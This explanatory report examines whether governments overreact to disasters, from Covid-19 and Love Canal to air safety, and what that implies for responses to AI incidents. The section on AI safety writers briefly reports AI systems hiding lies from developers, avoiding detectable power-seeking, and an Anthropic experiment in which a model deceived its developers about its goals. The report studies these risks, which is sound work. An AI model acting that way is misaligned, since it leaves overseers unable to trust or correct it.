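These replies weaken the claim that restrictions achieved nothing, but they do much less to rebut the complaint that governments neglected the harm restrictions would cause. Hallett, who thinks lockdowns saved lives, agrees that before imposing a lockdown, none of the four British governments seriously examined what it would do to children, vulnerable people or the economy. They also had no plan for ending it.

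### Is fear of AI extinction the new "Covid panic"?

Some opponents of AI regulation now cite the pandemic as a warning. Roger Bate's essay *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* (Brownstone Institute, 2026) argues that governments acting to prevent a catastrophe can describe their failures as necessary and use secrecy to hide costs. Hungary's decrees and Title 42 support the worry that emergency powers go uncorrected. The vaccine suspensions are a partial counterexample, because most of the larger countries reversed them within days of the regulator's review.

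*‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (Lind, 2026) makes a broader case against rushed regulation. Michael Lind, an American political writer, thinks existing laws are adequate for any threat from AI if legislators modify them as needed. He notes that Donald Trump and Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, have both taken roughly this view, though they agree on little else. Lind rejects both industry self-regulation and a comprehensive new law because, he argues, they treat AI as a single technology rather than a tool with separate uses in medicine, commerce, communications and national security.

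The evidence from Covid-19 supports his preference for specific rules. The vaccine suspensions did the most harm where they applied regardless of age, and the long school closures heavily burdened the people least at risk from the disease. But existing law did not protect Britain from excess. Ministers ordered people to stay at home under a 1984 public health act, with less scrutiny from Parliament than legislation written for emergencies would have required.

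British ministers were too calm in February 2020, and their delay led to a harsher response than they would have needed if they had acted earlier. "Panic" is therefore a poor description of the pandemic. Khan is right that prosecutors can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products, but prosecution usually follows the harm, and the pandemic showed how damaging it can be to wait when harm is growing fast.

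Lind could reply that the danger of Covid-19 was measurable, whereas the danger of extinction from AI is not. By the middle of March 2020, officials could watch hospital admissions double every few days and could see in Italy what came next. Estimates of extinction risk, including Carlsmith's, rest on a series of judgments without comparable data. That is a good reason to demand stronger evidence before imposing burdensome restrictions on AI, but it doesn't depend on anything that happened during the pandemic.

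## Why do governments overreact?

Ignorance explains only part of the overreaction in these cases, since most of the evidence against Germany's nuclear closures and the longest school closures was available at the time. Researchers have proposed other explanations, including the psychology of fear and the career risks to officials. Most of these also explain underreaction, so they are of limited use for predicting what a government will do.

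### Fear and small probabilities

People do not fear hazards in proportion to the deaths they cause. In studies from the late 1970s onwards, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate dozens of hazards, such as nuclear power, X-rays and bicycles. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable, deadly and able to kill many people at once scored highly on a scale the researchers called dread. The higher a hazard scored, the more strictly people wanted the government to regulate it. Efendic (2021) describes dread as a major influence on how risky people think something is. The Americans who drove instead of flying after September 11 were avoiding a dread risk.

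Fear also seems to make people less sensitive to probability. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this probability neglect. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people with strong emotions about an outcome focus on how bad it would be and pay little attention to how likely it is.

His main evidence is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001), in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*. They asked people how much they would pay to avoid taking part in a hypothetical experiment that carried some chance of a bad outcome. For some people the outcome was a $20 penalty, and for others it was a short, painful but harmless electric shock. The median answers were as follows.

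| Bad outcome | To avoid a 1% chance | To avoid a 99% chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | 18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | 1.4 |

The answers about money are roughly sensible, though $1 is a lot to pay to avoid an average loss of 20 cents. The answers about the shock are hard to reconcile. Paying $7 to avoid a 1% chance implies that a guaranteed shock is as bad as losing $700, while paying $10 to avoid a 99% chance implies that it is about as bad as losing $10. If voters think about terrorism or nuclear accidents in the same way, their demand for protection will hardly fall as the danger becomes less likely.

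Later research only partly supports this result. The shocks in the original experiment were imaginary. In *A shocking experiment*, Berns, Capra and colleagues (2007) gave real shocks to 37 people and found that they exaggerated small probabilities about as much as people do when they stand to lose money. On the curve fitted to their choices, a one in six chance (17%) counts as roughly 23%, so they were far from ignoring the odds. However, one in six was the lowest probability tested, so the study is weak evidence about very rare events.

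Klein and colleagues (2018), in *Many Labs 2*, tried to replicate Rottenstreich and Hsee's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* on a much larger scale. FORRT's online register of replications lists the attempt as a failure, with a very small effect in the opposite direction to the one predicted. However, the attempt tested attractive prizes instead of shocks, and Makani and colleagues (2024) cite five other laboratory studies in which emotional outcomes led to worse decisions. Fear probably does reduce people's attention to probability, but the figures of $7 and $10 may exaggerate how much.

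Outrage may have a similar effect. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* (Sunstein and Zeckhauser, 2010) describes a study that compared reactions to radiation from nuclear waste, which people blame on a company or government, with reactions to radon gas that seeps naturally into basements. People found the waste much more threatening even when the statistical risk was identical. The difference was about as large as the effect of making the risk 4,000 times greater.

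These experiments measured what individuals say they would do, and the evidence that governments behave the same way is weaker. In *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011) argue that governments neglect probability just as the public they answer to does, but the paper supports this with selected examples, such as shark attacks and terrorism. Some of the public's demand for protection may also be reasonable. Fear is unpleasant in itself, and Sunstein accepts that a measure can be worthwhile because it reduces fear. He adds that it may be sensible to plan for the worst case when nobody can assign a probability to a danger.

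### How alarm spreads

Public fear usually affects policy only once many people share it and are willing to say so. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this can happen even when the evidence of danger is weak. People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can think of examples. Talking about a danger gives everyone more examples to remember, which makes the danger seem more likely and leads people to talk about it more. Kuran and Sunstein call this cycle an availability cascade.

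It combines two simpler processes. In an informational cascade, people who know little about a subject adopt the belief that others seem to hold. Suppose the residents of a town each have a private hint about whether a waste dump is dangerous. Without any hints, the dump is equally likely to be dangerous or safe, and each hint is right two times in three. The residents give their opinions in turn. If the first two call the dump dangerous, a third whose own hint suggests that it is safe should still agree with them, because two hints outweigh one. The same applies to everyone who speaks later, so hundreds of people may agree because of only two hints. If the dump is in fact safe, both of those hints will be wrong one time in nine, and the whole town will then reach the wrong conclusion even though everyone reasoned sensibly.

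In a reputational cascade, people say what they think others want to hear. Sceptics keep quiet to avoid disapproval, and everybody else takes their silence for agreement.

Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York. Between 1942 and 1953 a chemical company put more than 21,000 tons of waste into an abandoned canal there, covered it with earth and sold the site to the local school board. The area then became a neighbourhood of more than 200 houses. After heavy rain made the canal overflow in 1976, newspapers reported that residents feared for their health. Tests found carcinogens in nearby basements, but at low levels that the federal Environmental Protection Agency did not consider threatening. A resident, Lois Gibbs, organised petitions and protests, and in August 1978 the state's health commissioner declared an emergency. New York's governor,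 who was in a close race for re-election, soon agreed to move 239 families.

In 1980 a study for the Justice Department reported chromosome damage in 11 of 36 Love Canal residents. *The New York Times* put it on the front page before government reviewers had checked it, and scientists later rejected it as flawed. Anyone who questioned such findings risked being accused of joining a cover-up. A panel appointed by the governor reviewed the evidence and endorsed none of the reports of serious illness, but this made little difference. In May, residents took two federal officials hostage, and the next day President Carter ordered the relocation of another 700 families.

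Later that year Congress passed the Superfund law to clean up abandoned waste sites, with $1.6 billion to spend over five years. By 1994 it had allocated $13.6 billion. *Fear Itself*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, cites an estimate by Kip Viscusi and James Hamilton that cleanup at most Superfund sites cost more than $100 million for each case of cancer avoided.

Kuran and Sunstein conclude that nobody has proved Love Canal ever posed a significant risk, which now looks a little too confident. Later research by the state's health department found no overall rise in cancer among former residents, but somewhat more premature births than expected. A more general weakness of the theory is that justified alarms spread in the same way as false ones. Kuran and Sunstein count the American civil rights movement as a cascade, and they accept that such campaigns often do good. Evidence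 of a cascade is therefore a reason to check the facts behind an alarm, but it does not show that the alarm is excessive.

### The official who gets the blame

A calm, well-informed official may still choose to overreact. Suppose that after a disaster there is a 2% chance of a second one, which would cost the public $10 billion. A $1 billion measure would certainly prevent it. The public would bear that cost through slightly higher prices and longer queues, and would hardly blame anyone for them. If the official did nothing and the second disaster happened, the official's career would be over. The table shows the public's losses in dollars and the official's in points of blame.

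| | No second disaster was coming (98%) | A second disaster was coming (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public's loss with the measure | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Public's loss without it | 0 | $10 billion | $0.2 billion |
| Official's blame with the measure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Official's blame without it | 0 | 100 | 2 |

On average, the measure costs the public five times as much as it saves, but it halves the blame the official can expect. The public benefits only if the chance of a second disaster is above 10%, which is the cost of the measure divided by the cost of the disaster. The official benefits if the chance is above 1%, so a self-interested official will overreact when it is between 1% and 10%.

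The same incentives can favour measures that achieve nothing. Suppose a useless measure also brings the official one point of blame, but lets the official claim to have acted, which cuts the blame for a second disaster from 100 points to 30. The official's average blame is 1.6 points, still less than the 2 points for doing nothing.

Before the first disaster, officials may instead have an incentive to underreact. If the public would forgive an official for failing to foresee an unfamiliar danger, the blame might be only five points. The official would then act only if the chance of disaster were above 20%, and would underreact if it were between 10% and 20%.

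### What voters reward

The figures in the table are invented, so the argument depends on whether real voters reward and punish politicians in this lopsided way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters reward a president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The study compared federal spending in more than 3,000 counties with how those counties voted in the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

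Raising relief spending from $1 to $10 per person gained the president's party about 0.77 percentage points of the vote, at a cost of about $27,000 per extra vote. Only direct payments to individuals had this effect. Community-wide aid, such as clearing debris, gained no votes, and neither did spending on preparedness. The government's spending followed the same pattern, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness from 1985 to 2004.

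Yet Healy and Malhotra estimate that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle, and about $15 in total. The $7 estimate has a wide margin of error, from about $1.60 to $13. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* cites expert estimates of $4 to $15. Preparedness prevents more damage than it costs at any of these figures.

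These results support the part of the argument about blame that explains why politicians neglect prevention before a disaster, but not the part that predicts they will spend too much on it afterward. In Healy and Malhotra's data, spending on relief rose with the damage in a county but spending on preparedness did not rise significantly, so floods and storms did not lead to the expected overspending on prevention. One reason may be that voters do not blame the government for a second hurricane as they would for a second terrorist attack. Federal disaster officials told Healy and Malhotra that the government concentrated on relief partly because it had been criticized for failing to help victims after major disasters in 1989 and 1992. If so, officials try hardest to avoid the kind of failure they were last blamed for.

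Voters may also care more about prevention than election results suggest. Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, surveyed Americans before, during and after the worst of the Covid-19 pandemic, and found that large majorities wanted more spending on prevention, even at the expense of relief. People also said they would reward candidates for it. Survey answers don't commit people to anything, but proposals for disaster prevention passed as often as other measures when Americans voted on them directly.

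Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters hear less about prevention than about relief, and they cite research showing that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief. If so, politicians neglect prevention partly because they misjudge what voters want, and publicity could do more to correct this than if voters really were indifferent.

### Overreaction by error and by design

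Most research treats overreaction as a mistake, but Maor distinguishes overreaction by error from overreaction by design. In the second kind, leaders knowingly choose a response that looks out of proportion because they expect it to work better than a measured one. During a bank run, for example, they may promise an enormous amount of help because a cautious promise might not reassure depositors enough to end the panic.

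Maor gives the example of Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, who said in 2012 that the bank would do "whatever it takes" to preserve the euro. The bank then announced a plan to buy the bonds of governments in difficulty, in unlimited amounts if necessary. Investors believed the bank, borrowing costs fell in Spain and Italy, and the bank never had to buy any bonds under the plan.

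This was probably not an overreaction in the strict sense, since its harms did not exceed the harm it prevented. Many of the successes that Maor calls overreaction by design are effective threats or promises, which do little harm if they work but could be disastrous if somebody tests them. A deliberate response fits the strict definition better when leaders expect it to do more harm than good but choose it because it will be popular.

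It is hard to show that a particular response was deliberate. Maor counts a response as deliberate only if policymakers saw the option as disproportionate, set its details in a way that was very likely to make it so, and planned and debated it carefully. Researchers need first-hand accounts to establish this, and few politicians will admit to overreacting on purpose for votes. The cases shown to be deliberate are therefore likely to be ones in which the politicians were proud of the result.

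### Policy windows

A shock also changes which measures can become law. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon concluded from 247 interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy that problems, proposed solutions and political moods develop largely separately. Experts and campaigners often start with a favourite solution and then look for a problem to attach it to. A disaster can give them a policy window, a short period in which measures that were politically impossible can pass. Because the window soon closes, politicians tend to choose from proposals that already exist.

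This often produces misdirected responses, because those proposals predate the disaster and may have had another purpose. The clearest example is the removal of Saddam Hussein, which some officials had wanted for years before September 11. But an old proposal can also suit a new problem. The Environmental Protection Agency was already working on a law about abandoned waste before the alarm over Love Canal, and Superfund did at least address that problem.

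Kingdon's theory is better at explaining events than at predicting them. Scholars usually identify a policy window after a law has passed, and it is hard to predict how long one will last or whose proposal will succeed. The theory also gives no reason to expect that measures passed after a shock will be too large. If the proposals ready at the time are modest and sensible, a shock may help them pass.

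### Do emergency powers ever go away?

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that crises enlarge governments permanently. A government takes on new powers in an emergency and gives up some of them afterwards, but it stays larger than it would otherwise have been. Higgs compares this to a ratchet. For example, fewer than one in ten American adults paid federal income tax before the Second World War. During the war, Congress extended the tax to most workers and, in 1943, made employers deduct it from wages, as they still do.

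Higgs argues that powers persist because officials and businesses come to depend on the new programmes, courts accept them as precedents, and the public gets used to them. Fear of blame probably contributes too, because anyone who abolishes a security measure will be blamed if an attack follows, but has almost nothing to lose by keeping it.

There are several objections to his argument:

- Governments also grew without crises. Sweden stayed out of both world wars, yet its government came to take a larger share of national income than the American one. The United States created Medicare, its health insurance programme for older people, during the prosperity of 1965.
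- Much of the growth in a crisis does reverse. American federal spending rose from about 10% of national output in 1940 to more than 40% in 1944, but by 1948 it was below 12%.
- The theory is difficult to test. Almost any power that survives a crisis seems to confirm it, and nobody knows how large the government would have become otherwise.
- A measure that lasts may deserve to. The United States began insuring bank deposits during the banking crisis of 1933, and few economists want to go back to the bank runs that came before.

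Higgs can answer the point about spending, because he cares more about the scope of a government's powers than about its budget, and a power can remain in law even if the government spends nothing on it. Hungary's repeated states of emergency fit his account, but the expiry of Britain's Coronavirus Act does not. The ratchet is best understood as a tendency that affects some powers, especially those without an expiry date, rather than a general law of government growth.

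### Too much, too little or the wrong thing

All but one of these mechanisms can produce too little action as well as too much.

| Mechanism | Too much action | Misdirected action | Too little action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dread and probability neglect | After a vivid event | When a frightening danger displaces a deadlier one | When people treat a small risk as zero |
| Availability cascades | When alarm spreads | When people agree on the wrong cause | When reassurance spreads |
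| Fear of blame | When voters punish only inaction | When visible action is enough | Before a danger is familiar |
| Deliberate choice | To impress markets, enemies or voters | When a popular target is not the real cause | To save money |
| Policy windows | Only if the ready proposals are excessive | When an old proposal does not fit | When the window closes first |
| Higgs's ratchet | When measures outlast the danger | When officials reuse old powers for new purposes | Not predicted |

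Probability neglect leads people to ignore some dangers altogether. Sunstein cites a study in which researchers told people that their chance of dying on any one car journey was 0.00000025, and 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Over a lifetime of perhaps 40,000 journeys, that chance adds up to about 1%. Sunstein also reports that more people buy earthquake insurance just after an earthquake, when the memory is fresh, and then steadily fewer do.

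Overreaction to one danger can also cause underreaction to another, because governments have limited money and attention. After September 11, the American government greatly increased its grants to fire departments, mostly to prepare for terrorism. Its other spending on preparing for natural disasters had fallen by the time Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005. Healy and Malhotra found that this spending fell from $1.59 per person in the three years before the 2000 election to $0.53 in the three years before the 2004 election.

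## Is overreaction the usual response to a disaster?

The wars after September 11, the German nuclear closures and the longest school closures are well known because many people think they went badly. They show that governments sometimes overreact, but estimating how often would also require counting the disasters after which governments did not overreact.

Suppose governments have responded to 1,000 large disasters. A writer who wanted three vivid examples of overreaction could find them whether governments had overreacted 50 times or 600. Even three cases drawn at random would prove little. If governments overreacted 37% of the time, all three would be overreactions about one time in 20.

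Some outcomes also attract more attention than others. Few people have a reason to write about a response that works, and an underreaction may go unnoticed until the next disaster of the same kind.

*Exploring the Process of Policy Overreaction*, a study of the Covid-19 lockdown decisions, calls overreaction "quite common". It cites earlier research for this, but its own opening examples are one success, the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and one failure, the wars after September 11. Maor's *Disproportionate policy response* argues that swings between underreaction and overreaction are the norm. This follows from punctuated equilibrium theory, which holds that officials can attend to only a few problems at once, so policies barely change for long periods and then change abruptly when a problem finally gets attention. But the theory concerns how officials respond to information, not whether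 a measure did more harm than it prevented, and an abrupt change may be an overdue one.

### How to measure the rate

To measure how often governments overreact, a researcher would start with a list of disasters chosen by size alone, such as every event since 1950 that killed at least 100 people. For each one, the researcher would record what the government did over the next five years, even if it did nothing. Several people would then independently estimate how much harm each measure caused and prevented, using only what officials could have known at the time. To detect underreactions, they would also have to list measures the government could have taken but didn't. If 30 out of 100 randomly chosen responses were overreactions, the true rate would probably be between about 20% and 40%.

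Any estimate of how often governments overreact to disasters would depend on what counts as one response. The response to September 11 is a single overreaction if it is scored as a whole, but scoring each measure separately would also count successes such as the stronger cockpit doors. Including only disasters above a minimum death toll would also exclude near misses, which matter a great deal for AI.

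Parts of this method already exist. *Incomplete assessments*, a paper on Covid-19 policy, recommends looking for both overreaction and underreaction and comparing each policy with a broad range of alternatives, so that researchers don't find only the kind of error they were looking for. *Pandemic preparedness systems and diverging COVID-19 responses within similar public health regimes* reports a survey in which experts in Denmark, Norway and Sweden rated their own country's response up to October 2020 on eight dimensions. Danish experts were the most likely to see an overreaction, and Swedish experts were the most likely to see an underreaction. Researchers could afford to repeat surveys like this for many disasters, but the surveys measure only perceptions.

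### Floods, storms and earthquakes

The nearest thing to a base rate comes from *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021), which covers 85 countries over eight years. Countries that had more disasters, or worse ones, were generally no more likely to improve their policies for reducing disaster risk. This held after the researchers controlled for income, hazard type and the quality of each country's initial policies.

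If overreaction were the usual response, worse disasters should have led to more new policy, but the study did not find that they did. This does not prove underreaction, because a country with good flood defences may be right to leave them alone. The study looked for improvements, so it could also have missed a large, harmful response.

The political scientist Thomas Birkland uses the term "focusing events" for sudden, rare and harmful events that draw attention to a problem. The encyclopedia article *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process* points out that not every disaster becomes a focusing event. According to a 2007 review of his book *Lessons of Disaster* (2006), Birkland also distinguishes simple policy change from policy learning. For example, a parliament can pass a law after a flood without having learned anything about floods.

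Birkland's *Lessons of Disaster* shows that Congress has changed American disaster law a lot but learned much less. Congress repeatedly made relief more generous after 1950 but gave little attention to mitigation, meaning measures that reduce the damage in advance. It created a flood insurance programme in 1968, but the government kept premiums artificially low, which encouraged people to build in places that flood. Between 1988 and mid-1996, the main federal grants for mitigation came to less than 2% of spending on general disaster relief. When the Midwest flooded in 1993, Congress raised the grants from 10% to 15% of the relief paid for each disaster, but states could still get them only after a disaster had struck.

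Project Impact, a programme begun in 1997, did help towns prepare in advance. An earthquake near Olympia, Washington, in 2001 did relatively little damage in Seattle, and supporters credited the programme. George W. Bush's government ended the programme that year, saying it was ineffective. Birkland concludes that the laws had not changed how officials behaved, because officials gain much more politically from immediate relief than from preparing for disasters. This agrees with Healy and Malhotra's findings about voters, though both studies concern only the United States.

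### Oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes

Natural hazards may be a poor guide to disasters that people can blame on a company or an official. *Policy Shock* (2017) covers such disasters, collecting studies from the United States, Europe and Japan on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes. Its final chapter, *Recalibrating risk* (Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues, 2017), quotes an earlier complaint that people so widely believe crises lead to regulation that the belief "remains virtually unexamined".

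Their book does not show how often governments overreact to disasters either. The editors deliberately chose cases in which rules changed after a crisis, because they wanted to study how regulation changes rather than whether it does. They suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation. Regulation can also change without a crisis, as it did when the United States created its programme to reduce acid rain in 1990.

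Responses to disasters vary in form as much as in size. *Recalibrating Risk* (Wiener, 2014) lists several things a government may do: replace officials, demand more information from companies, tighten standards, raise penalties, reorganise its agencies or pay for research. Some of these changes are only cosmetic, so the number of new laws would be a bad measure of overreaction.

Other critics object to how researchers classify responses. In *Rethinking disproportionate policy making by introducing proportionate politics*, Daugbjerg and McConnell argue that much of what Maor calls disproportionate policy is also "proportionate politics". A government faces a political threat as well as a practical one, and a measure that is far too large for the danger may be about right for keeping the government in office. This helps explain why governments overreact, but it does not mean that most policy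 is proportionate to the danger, and it makes no difference to the people a measure harms. The argument gives no reason to count fewer cases of overreaction.

### Responses that worked

About 1,500 people died when the *Titanic* sank in April 1912. The ship had lifeboat places for just over half of those aboard. This was more than British rules required, because officials had not updated them for such large ships. A nearby ship, the *Californian*, missed the distress calls because its only radio operator had gone to bed. In 1914, an international conference agreed that passenger ships should have lifeboat places for everyone and that large ones should keep a constant radio watch. It also agreed to pay for a patrol to report icebergs.

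The First World War delayed the agreement, but its main rules became standard. When the liner *Andrea Doria* sank off Massachusetts in 1956, the ship leaned so far that half of its lifeboats were useless. More than 1,600 people survived, largely because other ships heard its radio calls and came to help.

Even the response to the *Titanic* did some harm. In July 1915 the excursion ship *Eastland* rolled over at its dock in Chicago, and 844 people died. The ship was already unstable, and its owners had recently made it more top-heavy by adding lifeboats and rafts. The historian George Hilton blames the disaster on the campaign for more lifeboats that followed the *Titanic*. The new rules have probably saved far more people than that over the past century, but a rule that is good overall can still be dangerous for an unstable ship.

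American drug regulation had a clearer success. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded the next year with a law requiring companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration, used that law to hold back thalidomide in 1960 and 1961. The drug caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children elsewhere, but in very few Americans.

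Air-crash investigation has an even better record. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated in 2024 that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights between 1968 and 1977, but only one for every 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. Better engines and navigation explain part of the improvement, but many changes in design and training came from investigators' findings.

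Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a halt to advanced AI development, also cite air safety in *Will there be warning shots?*, a supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Another of their examples is the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967. NASA's engineers concluded that faulty wiring had probably started the fire and that pure oxygen in the cabin had made it worse. Six of the seven later attempts to land on the Moon succeeded. Investigators could work out what had caused these accidents, and the changes made afterward addressed those causes.

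All of these examples are hand-picked too, so they cannot show that good responses are common.

### Too little preparation after Covid-19

Governments that kept schools closed for too long during Covid-19 have also done too little to prepare for the next pandemic. In September 2021 the White House proposed spending about $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, early warning and protective equipment, and Congress never approved most of it. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion by the estimate Carlsmith uses, so the plan would have paid for itself by reducing the chance of another pandemic that costly by 0.4 percentage points. That seems a modest aim for $65 billion, so Congress probably underreacted.

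Other governments did somewhat more. The European Union set up a new health emergency authority in 2021, and the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement in May 2025, though they left the rules for sharing pathogens and vaccines to later talks.

A study of every large disaster would have to count the response to Covid-19 as both an overreaction and an underreaction. Emergency restrictions and long-term prevention involve different budgets, officials and interest groups, so governments can impose too many restrictions and still do too little to prevent the next pandemic.

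### Why many AI safety writers expect too little

Many people who worry about AI expect a weak or useless response to an early disaster. Carlsmith argues that warning shots may not be enough even if AI advances slowly enough to leave time to react.

1. Noticing a problem is not the same as solving it. Developers who penalise a system for lying may teach it to avoid only the lies they can detect, which corrects its observed behaviour but not its objectives.
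2. More capable systems may produce fewer warnings whether or not they are safer, because they can better predict which attempts to gain power people would catch. Developers could mistake this silence for success.
3. Some companies or governments may continue anyway, because they think the risk is low or want profit or power. More cautious competitors would then feel pressure to follow.

He compares the problem to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, but emissions were still making the problem worse when he wrote. He admits that harm from AI might be more sudden and easier to trace to a cause. This difference is important because there was no single day when most people discovered the danger of climate change.

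Only Carlsmith's third reason implies that people will do too little. The first two imply that their response may fail, and a failed response can still be very expensive. For example, a government could spend billions on tests that a capable system learns to pass. That spending would be misdirected, and possibly an overreaction too.

In *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry* (2025), Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, argues that a disaster works as a warning only if people already know what it would mean, recognise it quickly and know what to do next. She imagines an AI system that kills several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power failure, another blames a faulty update, and somebody suspects murder. By the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has lost interest.

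Elmore's real examples are less dramatic. AI safety researchers had expected that catching a system deceiving its developers about its goals would be reason to stop. When an experiment at Anthropic found such behaviour, experts argued about whether it was what they had feared. A reply to Elmore's post quotes the pseudonymous writer Gwern, who says a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". Nothing terrible happens in a near miss, so a person who already thinks the danger is small can find it reassuring.

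Yudkowsky and Soares add that a clear disaster will probably involve a fairly weak AI, since they think a superintelligent one would leave nobody able to respond. If terrorists used AI to make a biological weapon, companies could argue that the real danger was misuse and that they should build better AI to defend against it. In 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares described the public response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug", but that was before the company pauses and government interventions of 2026.

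Elmore campaigns for people to act now instead of waiting for a disaster, and her hospital story is invented. Confusion about a cause is common, as the long dispute over the origin of Covid-19 shows, but it does not always lead to inaction. For example, false beliefs about Iraq's weapons helped start a war. A commenter on Elmore's post points out that ChatGPT's release in 2022 led to a burst of policy-making without any disaster, though little of it lasted.

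### The LessWrong dispute

lc (2022) expects AI research to come close to a shutdown if the press can blame a large technology company for millions of deaths. The pseudonymous post, *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed*, appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk. It responds to the argument that governments would neglect an AI disaster because they still neglected pandemics after Covid-19 killed millions. lc thinks Three Mile Island is a better comparison, because people regard a pandemic as a natural event but a meltdown as somebody's fault. That accident caused no confirmed deaths, yet in lc's account it led to rules that made new American reactors unaffordable.

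Much of the dispute concerns gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them. Covid-19 might have started with a laboratory leak, though scientists still disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that even a small chance of a leak should have been enough to ban the riskiest experiments, since few people do them and the benefits have been negligible. In August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world, although the American government seemed ready to stop funding it. In lc's view this shows little about AI, because Covid-19 did not come from an American gain-of-function laboratory and the public never blamed one.

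The comparison shows how governments respond when they do not know whether research caused a disaster, but not how they would respond if they were sure it had. The anthrax letters of 2001 are closer to the second case. They killed only five people but were plainly deliberate, and within a year Congress tightened the rules on who could hold dangerous pathogens. This supports lc's distinction between natural and man-made disasters better than Three Mile Island does, because American reactor orders had almost stopped before that accident.

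Several replies to lc's post accept that a disaster would have some effect but doubt that it would help:

- Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI risk, thinks a disaster could either slow AI down or speed it up, and calls the post's title too confident. He doubts that a shock would turn a society that is handling AI very badly into one that handles it well.
- Donald Hobson imagines a nuclear explosion that some experts blame on an AI system and others on hackers, terrorists or an accident. A year later the evidence points to AI, but the explosion is no longer news.
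- TekhneMakre points out that AI chips have many other uses and that anyone can copy software, so a ban on AI research would be hard to enforce. The answer from lc is that losing the money and staff of large American companies would still slow research considerably.
- A commenter called Bucky expects strong regulation after a large disaster but not after a small one, and thinks small ones are more likely.

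Another reply to *Yes, AI research will be substantially curtailed* warns that Congress might accidentally outlaw useful safety work and encourage more dangerous kinds of research. AI research could then face heavy restrictions without becoming safer. In that case, both sides would be partly right, because lc predicts a strong response, while most of the critics doubt that it would do any good.

### How often do governments overreact?

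Overreaction is very probably not the usual response to disasters in general. Most large disasters are floods, storms and earthquakes, and the evidence points to little policy change and too little prevention after them.

Nobody has a useful estimate of how often overreaction follows disasters that people can blame on a company, a government or an enemy. The available evidence is compatible with a rate of one in ten or one in two. Researchers have mostly studied disasters that were followed by rule changes, and have seldom measured whether the new rules did more harm than they prevented.

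An AI incident would usually have a company to blame, so the record of floods and earthquakes probably understates the chance of a strong response. Bucky's distinction between large and small disasters seems a better starting point than any single rate, though it is still a guess. It also predicts only how strong a response will be, and a strong response can be a good one, as the drug law of 1938 was after about 100 deaths.

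## How have governments and companies responded to AI incidents so far?

Responses to AI incidents up to December 2026 have been mild compared with the wars, nuclear plant closures and lockdowns in the earlier cases. The most disruptive were the end of one robotaxi service, the withdrawal of two AI models for two and a half weeks, and two pauses in training at one company. But the incidents also did little damage, and several were near misses, so comparing the size of the responses alone is a poor way to judge whether they were wise.

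### The end of Cruise's robotaxis

On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked but hit her too, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) while trying to pull over. She survived with serious injuries.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had withheld video of one dragging a pedestrian. Cruise then stopped its driverless service nationwide and recalled 950 cars to update their software. By the end of the year, its chief executive had resigned and it had cut about a quarter of its staff. In 2024, Cruise admitted giving federal investigators a false report. General Motors, which had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise,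 stopped funding the robotaxi service that December.

General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis without an order from the regulator, citing the cost of expanding and the growing competition. Cruise could have applied to get its permits back, and it was already testing cars with safety drivers in other states. The concealment probably did Cruise as much damage as the accident. After a crash with a fire engine two months before the accident, the regulator had only asked Cruise to halve its fleet.

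Figures from Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, suggest that driverless taxis can save lives. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver. The company calculates that they had about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same cities. The evidence on deaths alone is thin, because at the average American rate, only one or two people would die over that distance with human drivers. Waymo's record also may not reflect how safe Cruise's cars were, because they ran different software.

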